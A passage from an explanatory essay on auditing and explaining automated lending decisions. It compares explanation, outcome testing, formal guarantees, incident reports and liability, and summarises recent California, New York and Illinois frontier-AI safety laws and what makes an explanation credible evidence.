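These proposals would cost banks money, and answering applicants' queries could reveal commercial secrets. The paper also assumes that the bank wants to lend to everyone who meets its standards, and it sets aside ethical objections to those standards. An explanation can be much more powerful when the objection is ethical or legal. If changing only the applicant's sex reverses the refusal, she has strong evidence of discrimination, even if the model predicts repayment well.

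### Testing decisions instead of explanations

Evidence about a system as a whole usually has to come from an auditor, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor does not need the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision, she must be able to submit files to the model and see the results. With that access, she can assemble her own test applicants and compare how the model treats men and women. Her tests may resemble an explanation method, but the auditor, not the bank, designs them. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank's explanations are then useless to her, although they acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how much an auditor can learn from queries alone.

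Their argument works well for questions an auditor already knows to ask. If she wants to know whether sex affects approvals, she should test the approvals. But a model with 21 inputs has 210 pairs of inputs and 1,330 groups of three that might matter in combination, and she may not think to test the one that does. If she tests only sex, age and postcode, she won't discover that the model penalises capital letters. An explanation that mentioned capital letters would give her a reason to test their effect.

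Bordt and colleagues accept that explanation methods help developers find faults in their own models. An auditor with access to the model can use the same methods. For example, she can run SHAP on a few hundred refusals, look for anything odd, and test decisions to check whether it is a real fault. The letters that the bank has chosen to send are a poorer guide, but the bank makes definite claims in them. If the bank says it refused an applicant because of her income, but the model refuses her at every income the auditor tries, the auditor has shown that the bank's statement is false.

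### What other tools can show

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. They recommended statistical evidence when people can define a good outcome precisely and can accept some bad ones while the evidence accumulates. For example, people could judge an automatic landing system by whether it has fewer accidents than human pilots. They preferred mathematical guarantees when people can state both the problem and its solution formally, as with encryption. They thought explanation suited problems where the aims are unclear and the inputs may be wrong, as is the case for many decisions about people.

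Regulators now also use or consider audits of a system's internals, incident reports and liability. An updated comparison might look like this.

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which facts led to a decision, and whether any were false or forbidden | Error rates and differences between groups |
| Outcome testing | Error rates and differences between groups | Why one person got a particular result, and what happens in untested conditions |
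| Audit with access to internals | Faults in the data, code or model that ordinary tests miss | Faults the auditor did not look for |
| Formal guarantee | That a precisely stated property holds in every case | Whether that property is the one that matters |
| Incident reports | Real failures, including ones nobody predicted | Failures nobody noticed, and how common failures are |
| Liability | Who must pay for a proven harm | Whether the system is safe before it harms anyone |

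A bank might be able to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score in its lending model. The proof would cover every possible applicant, which no series of tests could do, but the model could still discriminate by postcode. Incident reports are of little use in lending because nobody notices when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid.

Liability works mainly by changing incentives. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that under strict liability in American product law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages whatever the manufacturer's reasons for the design. This gives the manufacturer, which has the expertise to test its products, a reason to test them. A borrower who was refused a loan would find it much harder to prove her losses than a person injured by a product.

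The tools work best together. In the example of the two groups, outcome testing shows that the bank refuses group B twice as often, and the explanations identify short credit histories as the cause. The bank can then lend to a sample of people with short histories and find that only 5% default. If it drops the rule, it will refuse 10% of each group and gain 400 borrowers as reliable as its existing ones.

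### What three American states require of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws on the most powerful AI models that rely on several of these tools. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a bank's credit model is well outside its scope.

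Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers of such models must report serious safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes nearly the same duties.

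| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois reporting deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the Illinois starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

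None of these laws appears to use explanation as a test of whether a developer may release a model. The main duties in California and New York do not include explaining any output, and neither do the duties listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois law. California and New York do require a "justification" when a large developer significantly changes its framework or when a developer removes information from a published document, but this justification concerns the developer's conduct, not the model's output. This fits the laws' purpose, because an explanation of one answer reveals little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

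The Illinois audit is the biggest departure from earlier laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit and reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. A compliance audit can show that a developer followed its framework without showing that the framework was good.

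### When an explanation deserves weight

An explanation cannot show that a system is fair, but it can be strong evidence of how the system works. The strength of that evidence depends on how the provider produced the explanation and who checked it.

To rule out cherry-picking, the provider should fix its explanation procedure before making any decisions. A bank could register its explanation method, settings, comparison group and rule for selecting reasons with a regulator in January, then apply them to every refusal that year. The regulator should choose, or at least approve, the important settings.

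Someone else must also be able to reproduce the result. If the bank reports that an applicant's income mattered most, an auditor who repeats the calculation should get the same answer. To make this possible, the bank has to keep the version of the model and the file it used when it refused her, along with any random starting numbers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems do not store such information automatically, so developers have to plan for it at the design stage.

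A useful explanation makes predictions that could be wrong. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" is compatible with anything the model might do, but "We refused you because your debt payments exceed 40% of your income, and we would otherwise have lent" implies that the model would approve the same file with lower debt payments. Suppose an auditor tests an explanation on ten altered files, and a false explanation had a 50% chance of predicting each decision correctly. A false explanation would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰), so ten correct predictions are good evidence that the explanation is true of the model, at least for files like these.

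Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a required success rate for explanations. For example, a bank's explanations might have to predict the model's decisions on 95% of slightly altered files. The bank could then use more complicated reasoning for a few unusual applicants, and the regulator would know how often the explanations failed.

The person who runs these tests should be independent of the provider and should choose the altered files after the bank has committed to an explanation. Otherwise the bank could select cases where its explanation works. Independence also depends on who hires the auditor. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers in Illinois must retain an independent third party, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning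 auditors itself.

Refused applicants could do some of the checking too. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. An applicant could correct a mistake in her income, remove a debt she has already repaid, or change only her postcode, and see whether the decision changes. The bank would have to answer using the same model that refused her, and an auditor would need to confirm that it did.
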